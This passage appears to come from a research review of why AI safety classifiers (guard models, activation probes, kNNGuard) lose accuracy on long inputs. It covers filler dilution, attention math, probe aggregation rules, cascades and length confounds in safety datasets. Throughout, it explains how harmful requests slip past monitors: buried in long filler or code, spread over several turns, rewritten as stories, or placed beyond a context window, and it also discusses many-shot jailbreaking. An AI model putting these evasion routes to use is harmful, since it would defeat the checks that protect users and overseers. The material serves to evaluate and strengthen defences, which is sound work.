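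The control also has no harmless counterpart. A guard that flagged any highly repetitive text would score 100% on it, so measuring how often repetition alone causes false alarms would require a test on repeated safe passages.

### What else could cause the remaining fall?

Some inputs exceeded the length that a guard can process. Google based ShieldGemma on the Gemma 2 models, which have a context window of 8,192 tokens (*Gemma 2*, 2024). ShieldGemma classified every text as safe at the two longest settings in the results table, 16,384 and 32,768 words, which are far beyond that window. NVIDIA's documentation for version 3 of the Nemotron guard, *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025), gives a maximum of 8K tokens.

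But much of the decline happened inside these windows. At 4,096 words, or roughly 5,500 tokens, ShieldGemma's recall on the filler test had already dropped from 41% to 7%, and the Nemotron guard's from 78% to 37%. Llama Guard 3 lost 52 points even though all the test inputs should have fitted in the 128K-token window of Llama 3.1, the model it is based on.

Length might also harm a model's judgment even when the whole input fits in its context window and the model can find the relevant text. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) used irrelevant essays to pad 1,000 multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens each. Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of them word for word, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy still dropped when the researchers hid the irrelevant tokens from the model and kept the problem and the question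 the same distance apart, so they concluded that length alone does harm.

Liu (2026) disputes this reading in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Liu put statements such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in long texts and asked small language models for the code. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, one model (Qwen2.5-1.5B) answered at least 96% of the questions correctly. When Liu hid the filler from the model, accuracy fell to about 50%. Hiding tokens leaves a long gap in the positions, which did not occur in the model's training, so the gap itself may have caused the drop. Accuracy was far lower, between 11% and 21%, when the text was full of similar statements giving other secret codes, some of them for the same river.

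Liu's results are compatible with the SafetyNIAH results because finding a code is an easier task. The question names the river, so the model can look for matching words. A guard has to check every sentence against every rule in the policy, and nothing in its question resembles the harmful passage. Harmless text that a model could ignore when searching for a code may therefore still draw a guard's attention away from the harmful passage.

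Chen and colleagues also tested the six guards on many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that places many example dialogues with harmful content before the real request. Average recall fell from 93% on prompts of about 4,000 words to 39% on the longest, which run to 58,000. Dilution evidently explains little of this drop, because harmful material fills these prompts. Part of the drop came from YuFeng-XGuard, whose outputs couldn't be parsed for 88% of the prompts because the example dialogues caused it to depart from its own output format.

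### How attention spreads out

Chen and colleagues looked for the cause of dilution inside the six guards, starting with attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. When the model processes a token, every head gives a score $s_j$ to each token it can see and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

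$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The attention weights always add up to 1, so more attention to one token leaves less for the others. The guard computes its verdict at the last token, where the weights determine how much each part of the text contributes directly.

An invented example shows what filler does. Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens, each with a score of 2, and every filler token has a score of 0. A harmful token then has a weight of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ before normalisation, against 1 for a filler token. With $N$ filler tokens, the passage receives this share of the attention:

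$$\frac{50e^2}{50e^2 + N}$$

The harmful tokens' share falls from 65% with 200 filler tokens to 1.1% with 32,000. Their scores don't change, but the 32,000 filler tokens together outweigh them.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that this must eventually happen to every softmax head in a standard language model. Scores can't grow without limit, so the weight on any one token approaches zero as the number of tokens grows. A larger gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant tokens delays the effect, but *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the gap must grow with the logarithm of the text's length. In the example, going from 200 to 32,000 filler tokens is a 160-fold increase, so the gap would have to grow by $\ln 160 \approx 5.1$, to about 7.1, for the passage to keep its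 65% of the weight.

| Score gap | Share among 200 filler tokens | Share among 32,000 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 1.1% | 57-fold |
| 4 | 93% | 7.9% | 12-fold |
| 5.7 | 99% | 32% | 3-fold |
| 7.1 | 99.7% | 65% | 1.5-fold |

In the real guards, the share of the last token's attention that went to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words. Attention to the filler rose, while attention to the template fell slightly in most models. In the control with copies, the harmful text received more attention at the longest length than at the shortest.

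A three- to fivefold fall is much smaller than the 57-fold fall in the example, so a gap of 2 is probably too small for the heads that matter most. Veličković and colleagues found that the highest and lowest scores differed by an average of 5.7 and 5.8 in two Gemma models reading about 4,000 tokens of code. A gap of 5.7 would produce a threefold fall in the example. This match is only suggestive, because they measured the gap between extreme scores in general language models, and the gap between harmful and harmless tokens in a guard could be smaller.

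### A few heads do most of the finding

The measured figure also averages over attention heads that behave very differently. Some spread their attention over the whole text or direct it mostly at the template, while a few concentrate on the harmful passage. Across the six guards, the 5% of heads that attended most to the passage accounted for 28% to 52% of all the attention it received.

To find heads that single out the passage consistently, Chen and colleagues calculated a selectivity ratio for each one:

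$$\sigma = \frac{\text{attention to the passage} \,/\, \text{tokens in the passage}}{\text{attention to the filler} \,/\, \text{tokens in the filler}}$$

A head that attends equally to all tokens has a ratio of 1. The heads were ranked by this ratio at each length, and the 5% with the best average rank were selected. Most of these heads lie between 40% and 70% of the way through the model's layers. In long texts, they still attend more to the passage than to other tokens, although the attention it receives shrinks.

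Heads of this kind exist before a model is trained as a guard. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* that less than 5% of the heads in ordinary language models do most of the copying of facts from a long text. Disabling these heads made the models miss the fact or invent another, while disabling the same number of random heads had much less effect. Further-trained versions of a model used largely the same heads as the original.

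Chen and colleagues found something similar when they compared each guard with the language model it came from. The heads ranked in a similar order in both models, with a correlation of at least 0.74 at the longest length. But the top 5% of heads accounted for 8 to 20 percentage points more of the attention to the passage in the guard than in the original model. Safety training apparently strengthened existing heads rather than creating new ones. At 32,768 words, the guards' top heads directed an average of 3% to 15% of their attention to the passage, even though a 100-word passage makes up 0.3% of such a text.

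### From attention to the verdict

A guard's verdict depends on the margin between its scores for "unsafe" and "safe" at the last token. On harmful texts, the average margin shrank in all six guards as the filler grew, and in several of them the margin fell below zero for many texts, which changed the verdict to "safe". When copies of the passage replaced the filler, the margins showed no general decline.

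The verdict depends only on the sign of the margin, so the same drop can flip one verdict and leave another unchanged. If filler lowers every margin by 2, a text that started at 5 is still flagged as unsafe at 3, while one that started at 1 ends at −1 and passes as safe. A guard that flags most harmful texts with a wide margin can therefore lose much of its attention to them before its recall drops.

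Liu found a similar threshold in the search for secret codes. One model's performance barely fell until its attention to the right statement dropped to about 0.35, roughly half the level in a short text. Below that, performance fell quickly. In texts full of competing statements, attention to the right one predicted the model's performance far better than length did.

The margins with copies were stable, and Chen and colleagues report no loss of recall in the control for the six guards they analysed, so most of the control's average 17.9-point fall presumably came from the other seven models. These include ShieldGemma, which has a short context window, and WildGuard, which produced many unreadable outputs.

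To check whether the three measurements move together, Chen and colleagues averaged attention, margin and recall for each of the six guards at each of the eight lengths, which gave 48 data points. The correlation was 0.76 between attention and margin, and 0.88 between margin and recall. All three quantities fall with length, which alone would make them correlate, but after controlling for length the correlations were still 0.65 and 0.83. Some of the remaining correlation may reflect permanent differences between the six guards, and the researchers say these figures don't prove causation.

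### Keeping only the harmful passage

Two experiments directly changed the guard models' attention, using harmful texts of 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 words. In the first, Chen and colleagues hid different parts of the texts from the six models.

| Visible text (besides the template) | Share flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|
| Everything | 47.8% |
| Only the harmful passage | 70.2% |
| An equal amount of random filler | 24.0% |

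Removing the filler recovered 22 points, so the guards had missed many passages they could recognise without it. Recall fell when the part left visible was harmless, so shortening the text didn't help by itself.

The 24% in the last row is odd, because the text visible to these guards contained nothing harmful and the filler had passed a filter made of guard models. Hiding most of a text seems to cause some "unsafe" verdicts by itself, which may also explain a few of the correct verdicts in the second row. But in Liu's experiments, hiding tokens made models worse at finding a statement that was still visible. If the same happened here, 70.2% would understate how well the guards recognise the passage. A cleaner test would delete the filler and give the guard the passage as an ordinary short input.

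The second experiment left the text intact and increased the last token's attention to the harmful passage, but only in the selective heads. The researchers multiplied the passage's attention weights by 2, 4 or 8, then rescaled all the weights to add up to 1. A head that gave the passage 10% of its attention would give it about 47% after multiplication by 8. Recall rose by 1.5 points with a multiplier of 2, 3.8 points with 4 and 6.4 points with 8. The same change in an equal number of random heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

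This is the best evidence that the selective heads help cause the verdict, because the text, its length and the harmful share all stayed the same. But even the eightfold increase recovered less than a third of what the guards gained when only the passage was visible, possibly because the intervention changed attention only at the last token. By then, the filler has already influenced how the model represents the tokens in between, and stronger attention at the end can't undo that. Chen and colleagues proposed two remedies, one that uses the selective heads and one that splits the text into shorter segments.

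## Do classifiers that read a model's activations cope better with long inputs?

In the guard models that Chen and colleagues examined, filler reduced attention to the harmful passage from the last token, where the guard computes its verdict. An activation probe can avoid this problem because it can score the hidden state at every token, including those inside the harmful passage. It then has to combine thousands of scores into one verdict, and its performance on long inputs depends heavily on how it combines them.

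### From token scores to one verdict

Suppose a probe gives each of the $n$ tokens in a text a score $v_j$, with higher scores for more harmful content. The simplest verdict is the mean:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j$$

A softmax-weighted mean sets each token's weight as an attention head does, by applying the softmax function to a second score $q_j$:

$$f_{\text{softmax}} = \frac{\sum_j e^{q_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}$$

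An attention probe learns $q_j$ separately from $v_j$, while a simpler version uses the same score for both. The maximum ignores every token except the highest-scoring one:

$$f_{\max} = \max_j v_j$$

A compromise is to average the scores within a short window of $w$ neighbouring tokens, slide the window along the text, and keep the highest average:

$$f_{\text{window}} = \max_{t}\ \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=0}^{w-1} v_{t-k}$$

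In this invented example, ten adjacent harmful tokens each score 4 and harmless tokens score 0, with $q_j = v_j$ and a window of ten tokens. The last column shows a harmless text in which one token scores 4 by accident.

| Rule | 10 harmful tokens among 100 | 10 harmful tokens among 10,000 | 1 stray token among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| Softmax-weighted mean | 3.43 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
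| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Best window of 10 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |

The mean shrinks in proportion to the text's length, so a threshold of 0.3 would flag the short text and miss the long one. Softmax weighting has the same weakness here as in a guard's attention heads, because the harmful tokens' share of the weight drops from 86% in the short text to 5% in the long one.

The maximum keeps the signal at any length, but it also gives the stray token the same score as the harmful passage. Longer texts have more stray tokens. If one harmless token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold by accident, and these accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a harmless text is

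$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

This chance is about 1% for 100 tokens and 63% for 10,000. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the true chance would probably be lower, but it still rises with length.

Averaging over a window of ten tokens solves this problem in the example because one stray token can't raise the average by much. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic similarly average their probes' scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a single high score doesn't flag a whole exchange. In live use, they replace the window with a running average that gives recent tokens the most weight, because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

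### When averages work well

Averages can work better for texts of ordinary length. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of combining activations from Llama-3.3-70B to identify conversations in which a language model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Attention-weighted, softmax-weighted and plain averages did best, and a probe that used only the last token did consistently poorly.

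The researchers say this is because the label often depends on the whole conversation. Probes that took a maximum came close to the others on one set of medical texts, perhaps because specific words determined the label there. The attention probe also had weaknesses. In handwritten tests, its score could drop when a harmful request followed a harmless one, as when a user asked for a three-day Barcelona itinerary and then for advice on harassing people.

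### Probes for Gemini

The most extreme test of length comes from Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nearly all the training examples were short, with attack prompts below 10,000 tokens. The long harmless test prompts were users' coding questions padded with related software repositories, and they averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For the long attacks, the researchers placed a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

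They proposed two new designs. Both pass each hidden state through a small neural network and then score it with several "heads", each of which can learn a different sign of harm. *MultiMax* adds together each head's highest score in the text. The *rolling-window* probe computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. They set the threshold using the same data, which contained no long prompts, and weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

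| Probe | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Softmax attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Maximum of a running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Rolling window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
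| Softmax attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |

These results closely match the invented example. The two probes that average over the whole text missed most of the long attacks. The MultiMax probes caught nearly all of them but raised far more false alarms. The rolling window made few errors of either kind. Its percentages are consistent with 7 misses among 231 long attacks and 10 false alarms among 812 long harmless prompts.

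Kramár and colleagues write that softmax attention probes fire too often on long inputs, but their table contradicts this. The attention probe trained on short prompts raised no false alarms on long inputs, but it missed attacks. The designs that fired too often used a maximum, including one trained with softmax attention and then switched to a maximum for testing, which flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

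Some of the errors may come from using one threshold for all lengths. An average over the whole text falls as harmless text is added, so a threshold set on short prompts becomes too high and the probe misses harmful inputs. A maximum can only stay the same or rise as the text grows, so the same threshold becomes too low and the probe flags harmless inputs. Adding heads may make this worse, because the probe then sums more maxima. Separate thresholds for long inputs might have reduced both kinds of error.

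Softmax attention also worked well after training on long prompts, possibly because it learned to give harmful tokens much larger weights. In the invented example, raising $q_j$ from 4 to 10 for the harmful tokens would give them 96% of the weight among 10,000 tokens. However, training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory, so the software had to keep loading them in batches.

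The researchers also searched for designs automatically with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tested about 2,500 designs and arrived at variations on MultiMax. The final design had a false alarm rate of 1.72% on long prompts and missed 4.76% of long attacks. Unlike the other designs trained on short prompts, it benefited indirectly from long prompts, because the search used some of them to decide which programs to keep.

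*Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) tested MultiMax independently on a different task. The researchers inserted personal data into half of a set of documents cut to 2,048 tokens and trained probes to detect it. MultiMax classified all 100 test documents correctly, compared with 72% for a probe that averaged the hidden states into one vector. The two probes also used different layers of the language model, so averaging may not explain the whole gap.

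### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Because probes take so little compute, developers can use one to screen every input and reserve a more compute-intensive classifier for doubtful cases. This arrangement is called a *cascade*. The Gemini system passes an input if its probe score is below a lower threshold and treats it as an attack if the score is above an upper threshold. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, decides the cases in between.

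The cascade had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone when it sent about 8% of inputs to Flash. An appendix to the paper gives about 3% for the same setting, so the exact share is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade could do better than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Sending more inputs to Flash eventually increased the error rate, because the probe was right in some cases where Flash was wrong.

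Anthropic's cascade escalates a similar share of traffic but uses a different rule. Cunningham and colleagues send every exchange that scores above a single probe threshold to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial, about 5.5% of traffic was escalated this way. The final score for these exchanges weights the probe at 55% and the larger classifier at 45%.

If a harmful passage is so diluted that the probe scores the input below the cascade's lower threshold, the language model never receives the input. The way the probe combines scores therefore matters even when the language model is a strong classifier.

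### What the Gemini probes did not solve

The rolling-window probe matched or beat Flash on most kinds of attack, but not on all of them:

| Test set | Rolling-window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless security conversations | 11.48% | 19.67% |
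| *Missed attacks* | | |
| Short attacks | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several messages | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Attacks that built up over several messages were harder for the probe to detect than attacks in very long prompts. A conversation may begin with ambiguous questions and become clearly malicious only later, and a ten-token window can't add up weak evidence from different messages. The hidden states can carry earlier context forward, but that evidently wasn't enough. The attacks in the training data also included only 41 such conversations.

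Attacks rewritten as stories got past the probe more than 40% of the time. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. They also tested only whether probes detect harmful inputs, so the results don't show whether a probe could stop a response partway through. Many of the confidence intervals overlap, and they don't recommend any single design as the best.

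False alarms on harmless security questions are a further problem, because experts use many of the same words as attackers. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found similar errors in probes for chemical and biological weapons. They argue that both softmax weighting and the maximum let a few technical terms decide the verdict. Their probe first averages the scores in every 16-token window, then averages the $K$ highest windows:

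$$f_{\text{top-}K} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in T_K} \bar{v}_t$$

Here $\bar{v}_t$ is the average for the window ending at token $t$, and $T_K$ is the set of the $K$ windows with the highest averages. With $K = 8$, the ten harmful tokens in the invented example would give a score of about 2.5 at either length, while the stray token would give 0.25.

The method also penalises uneven scores on harmless training examples. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it raised the share of harmful exchanges detected by 35.55% relative to strong earlier probes for streaming text. The weapons-related exchanges averaged about 3,000 tokens. On general high-stakes conversations of about 300 tokens, the advantage nearly disappeared, and other probes sometimes did slightly better.

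The eight averaged windows can all come from a single passage of 23 tokens because they overlap. A harmless paragraph full of technical terms could still fill all eight, which may be why the researchers added the penalty.

### A guard that compares inputs with stored examples

Reading activations doesn't help much with long inputs if the classifier uses only those of the last token. kNNGuard, which Abdelfattah and colleagues introduced in 2026, works in this way. It needs no training, only 50 harmless and 50 harmful example prompts. For each new prompt, it takes the last token's hidden state at nine layers of a language model and finds the 13 nearest stored examples at each layer. The score for a layer is

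$$s = \frac{\sum_i y_i / d_i}{\sum_i 1/d_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to example $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one. If nine of the 13 neighbours are harmful and all are equally distant, the score is 9/13, or 0.69. The guard then averages the layers, giving more weight to those that best separate the two groups of examples.

A second branch makes the same comparison with a sentence encoder, a small separate model that turns a text into one list of numbers. The standard encoder, MiniLM, processes only the first 256 tokens. The guard uses the more decisive of the two branches' scores, or blends them if they are similarly decisive.

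Ronchetti tested kNNGuard with two language models of about 4 billion parameters on prompts from Aegis 2.0. The activation branch's AUROC fell from 0.74 on prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.501 to 0.601) on those above 1,000, which is little better than guessing. The complete guard's AUROC fell less, from 0.778 to 0.721, because the encoder branch still scored 0.785 on the long prompts.

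### Three causes of the decline

One possible cause, proposed by Ronchetti, is that the last token's hidden state drifts systematically as the text gets longer, so a long harmless prompt no longer lies close to short harmless examples. The evidence comes from HaluBench, a benchmark for checking whether an answer agrees with a source passage. With Qwen3.5-4B, the similarity between the average stored example and the average new input was 0.84 for short inputs, 0.18 for medium ones and 0.26 for long ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

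Length may not explain all of this shift. The short stored examples came from one of the six collections in HaluBench, and the longer inputs may come largely from others, so the subject and style could also have changed. The similarity was also lower for medium inputs than for long ones, so it didn't fall steadily with length.

Truncation is the second cause. HaluBench puts the question and answer after the source passage, so in every input above 1,000 tokens, MiniLM's limit cut them off and left nothing to check. But removing the limit couldn't have made the encoder work on this task. It performed close to chance even on short inputs that fit within the limit, because comparing general summaries of texts is a poor way to find one wrong detail.

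The third cause is dilution, as in guard models that compute their verdict at the last token. In the longest test input, a single hidden state has to represent 6,459 tokens.

### Longer examples and more scoring points

Ronchetti tried several repairs that required no training. The results below are for harmful content in prompts longer than 1,000 tokens, averaged over the two models.

| Version | Activation branch | Encoder branch | Complete guard |
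|---|---|---|---|
| Short examples only | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| Short and long examples in one set | 0.672 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| Separate set of long examples | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| Separate set, new encoder and windowed scoring | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

When the guard has separate sets of short and long examples, it compares prompts above 256 tokens only with the long ones, and its handling of short prompts doesn't change. Mixing both lengths in one set made the complete guard slightly worse on short prompts.

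Matching the length of the examples can't be the whole reason for the improvement. MiniLM cuts both the examples and the new prompts to 256 tokens, yet its AUROC rose from 0.785 to 0.894 with the long examples. The openings of long prompts probably resemble one another in content or format, which would make the long examples better matches even after they are cut. This resemblance could also explain some of the activation branch's gain.

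For windowed scoring, the guard also reads the hidden state at every 256th token and averages the two highest scores. The language model still processes the text only once. Averaging the top two scores raised the activation branch from 0.722 to 0.828, compared with 0.815 when using only the highest score. Each hidden state can also contain information from all the earlier text, so the windows aren't independent segments.

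The same method made results worse on HaluBench, where the AUROC for long inputs fell from 0.607 to 0.562. The answer comes at the end of the input, so hidden states from earlier positions can't show whether it agrees with the passage. Windowed scoring helps only if part of the text can be judged without the text after it.

The best complete guard for harmful content combined MiniLM with the separate set of long examples rather than with windowed scoring. MiniLM alone did slightly better (0.894 against 0.886), so a small encoder limited to the first 256 tokens was more accurate on these prompts than any version of the activation branch.

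### Natural long prompts and hidden passages

Ronchetti explains this result by comparing parts of the long prompts. In the Qwen test, the encoder had an AUROC of 0.827 on the first 256 tokens, 0.834 on a segment from the middle and 0.808 on the last segment. In the Gemma test, the figures were 0.853, 0.875 and 0.847. Signs of harm ran through the whole text, so the encoder lost little by ignoring most of it.

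The long attacks on Gemini, the documents with inserted personal data, and the needle tests by Chen and colleagues are different because researchers placed a short passage in otherwise harmless text. An encoder limited to the first 256 tokens would miss any passage that came later. A plain average would also fail, although it can work when harm runs throughout the text. If a tenth of the tokens in the invented example were harmful, the mean would be 0.40 whether the input had 100 tokens or 10,000.

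A high score on natural prompts can also be misleading, because the encoder may have detected a format common among harmful long prompts, such as an elaborate role-play introduction, rather than the harm itself. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) used only superficial features, namely text lengths and position in the conversation, and reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 in the standard test for injection probes.

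Neither kind of test can replace the other. An attacker can hide one request in a huge block of code, so the constructed tests are relevant to security even if such inputs are rare. But they may exaggerate how much a guard misses when moderating ordinary long prompts. The Aegis prompts reach only a few thousand tokens and come from one dataset, so they can't show how often harm is spread throughout contracts, chat logs or whole books.

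## Can length alone explain a safety judgment?

Kale and Vishwanath got a high AUROC using only text lengths and position. This is an example of a *length confound*, a link between length and the safety label that lets a classifier or metric succeed by tracking length. For example, if harmful training examples are usually longer, a classifier can lower its error by treating length as evidence of harm. A length confound can also make a metric misleading when the texts change. A safety score may rise or fall because a new chatbot writes longer answers, even if they are no more or less harmful than before.

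### How length becomes linked to the label

A chatbot can refuse a harmful request in one sentence, but complying usually takes a list of steps, a letter or a program. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) collected Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to 1,000 harmful requests, and half of the responses began "I cannot provide information". Even when the researchers told the model to analyse why each request was harmful, 94% of its responses opened with a standard refusal, and the average length was 36 words. If a training set contains such refusals as safe examples and full answers as harmful ones, a guard can classify many of them correctly from length.

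A prompt's length can also be correlated with whether it is a jailbreak. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts that people shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, including 1,405 jailbreaks. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times the length of the other prompts, and grew longer over the year. Their length peaked in June, September and November 2023, the months when OpenAI released ChatGPT versions with stronger safeguards.

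A length rule would still have been a poor jailbreak detector. The ratio implies that the non-jailbreak prompts averaged about 370 tokens, while one of the 11 largest families of jailbreaks averaged 328. Many of the non-jailbreak prompts were elaborate role-play instructions from prompt-sharing websites, so they were probably much longer than what most people type into a chatbot.

Harm can also be associated with shorter text. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues used, toxic comments tended to be shorter than harmless ones. A safety classifier that learned from jailbreaks to associate length with harm would do worse on insults.

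The way researchers assemble a dataset can make length a perfect predictor of the safety label. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tests a method for tracking risk over a conversation on 1,800 conversations from the CoSafe collection. The unsafe conversations have three turns and the safe ones have one, so counting turns gives an AUROC of 1.0. Two simple versions of the method's risk score also reached 1.0, but that result is not evidence that they detect risk.

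### How much length reveals in current datasets

Length is a much weaker clue to safety in three widely used collections of labelled responses. In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, Kadadekar (2026) measured how well several simple features separate safe from unsafe responses. The last two rows below use text encoders such as MiniLM, and the ranges cover four encoders.

| What the score uses | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
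|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Standard refusal phrases | 0.523 | 0.513 | 0.506 |
| 12 features of style, including length | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Similarity to the average safe response | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Difference between the safe and unsafe averages | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |

Length does little better than guessing, perhaps partly because standard refusals are rare in these data. At most 5.1% of the safe responses and 2.0% of the unsafe ones begin with one.

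Even this weak baseline was useful as a comparison. Other researchers had proposed using similarity to the average safe response to detect hidden bad behaviour in a model. In Kadadekar's test, this similarity score did worse than length with every encoder on two of the three collections, and it beat length by at most 0.016 on BeaverTails.

The figures may understate the role of length in training, because Kadadekar matched the data first. He kept only BeaverTails prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses, and only PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Matching removes differences between prompts, including any tendency of harmful prompts to get longer or shorter responses. A guard trained on the full collection could also use the prompt itself as a shortcut. Classifiers that used only the prompt scored 0.679 to 0.731 on all of BeaverTails, but 0.522 to 0.548 on the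 matched part.

Other clues, such as refusal phrases, could also explain a safety judgment. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, audited WildGuardMix, the training data for the WildGuard guard model. It contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, the training data for another guard, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful. A guard trained on either set could learn to treat refusal phrases, short responses, or both as signs of safety, and its accuracy on similar test data wouldn't show which it had learned.

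### A label that length almost gives away

The clearest case of a length confound in safety research comes from a study of activation probes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, asked whether probes can predict if a model will respond unsafely, as opposed to merely recognising that a request is harmful. A model can recognise a harmful request and then refuse it. Their score for a prompt $x$ is

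$$\Delta(x) = P_{\text{harm}}(x) - P_{\text{refusal}}(x)$$

where one probe estimates whether the request is harmful and another estimates whether the model will refuse. A high score means that the model has probably recognised a harmful request but may answer it anyway.

One of their five scenarios changed the persona that the model adopted. The probes seemed to do well here: they beat a baseline that scored the prompt and response together in 11 of 12 runs and tied with it in the other, with an average AUROC lead of 0.204. Li and colleagues then tried predicting the same labels from response length, using 800 items per model.

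| Model | Probe score | Response length alone | Probe's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.728 | 0.995 | −26.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.583 | 0.655 | −7.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.665 | 0.640 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.548 | 0.710 | −16.2 |

Only the Mistral probe scored higher than length alone, and only by 2.5 points. Li and colleagues reclassified the scenario from a clear win for the probes to "length-confounded". They kept Mistral as a possible exception but noted that the 2.5 points are a difference between raw scores, not an estimate of what the probe adds after controlling for length.

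The table shows that on Llama the label was almost interchangeable with response length, so any classifier with access to the response could have scored close to 1.0 without judging its content. The baseline had that access and still lost to the probes in nearly every run, so the probes' apparent success seems due in large part to a weak baseline. The table doesn't show that the probes were measuring length. Their score, as defined, depends only on the prompt, which may hold clues to how long the response will be, but the response itself hasn't been written yet.

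### Item numbers that gave away the answer

Another scenario in the same study presented each request either as part of a benchmark or as casual conversation, to test whether the framing changed the model's behaviour. The text around the requests contained a different clue to the labels, because it included item numbers that were correlated with them. If, say, most of the harmful requests had numbers below 500, a probe could learn to detect low numbers. The same requests also appeared in both the training and test data, so a probe could do well by memorising them.

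A standard check had missed this problem because a classifier can easily pass a test for one shortcut while relying on another. Li and colleagues had replaced words with synonyms to see whether the probes depended on particular wording, and the AUROC fell by just 0.7 points. But the replacements left the numbered text around each request intact, so the probes could still use it as a clue.

For a follow-up study, the researchers set every item number to the same value. They also grouped each model's 1,000 rows by identical content, which produced 700 groups, and kept each group entirely in training or testing. They then trained new probes to predict unsafe responses directly from the last token of the prompt. A response counted as unsafe if at least three of four judges called it unsafe.

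The new probes reached an AUROC of 0.983 on Llama, 0.938 on Gemma, 0.899 on Mistral and 0.889 on Qwen. Within the 500 harmful requests, they scored between 0.810 and 0.973. The second result matters more because a probe can't score well there just by recognising harmful requests. But three of the four models gave only about 40 to 50 unsafe responses, so the estimates for them are rough. The probes, labels and response format changed along with the item numbers, so the new scores can't show how much the item numbers had inflated the old ones.

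The repair covered only the framing scenario. The persona scenario kept its old labels, and its length confound remains.

### Do longer answers change the score?

A metric can change with length even if no classifier has learned to use length as a signal. A streaming guard checks an answer repeatedly as it is generated, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. A chatbot update that makes answers longer can therefore raise the guard's false alarm rate per answer, even though neither the guard nor the harmfulness of the answers has changed.

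*TRACE* (2026), which describes a streaming detector, checks for this effect by sorting responses into five groups by length. It compares the detector with a rival, Kelp, in 30 combinations of language model, dataset and length group. The detector had higher recall than Kelp in 24 combinations and equal recall in two, so its advantage in recall doesn't come from a few very long responses. Its false alarm rate was lower in 11 combinations, equal in 11 and higher in eight.

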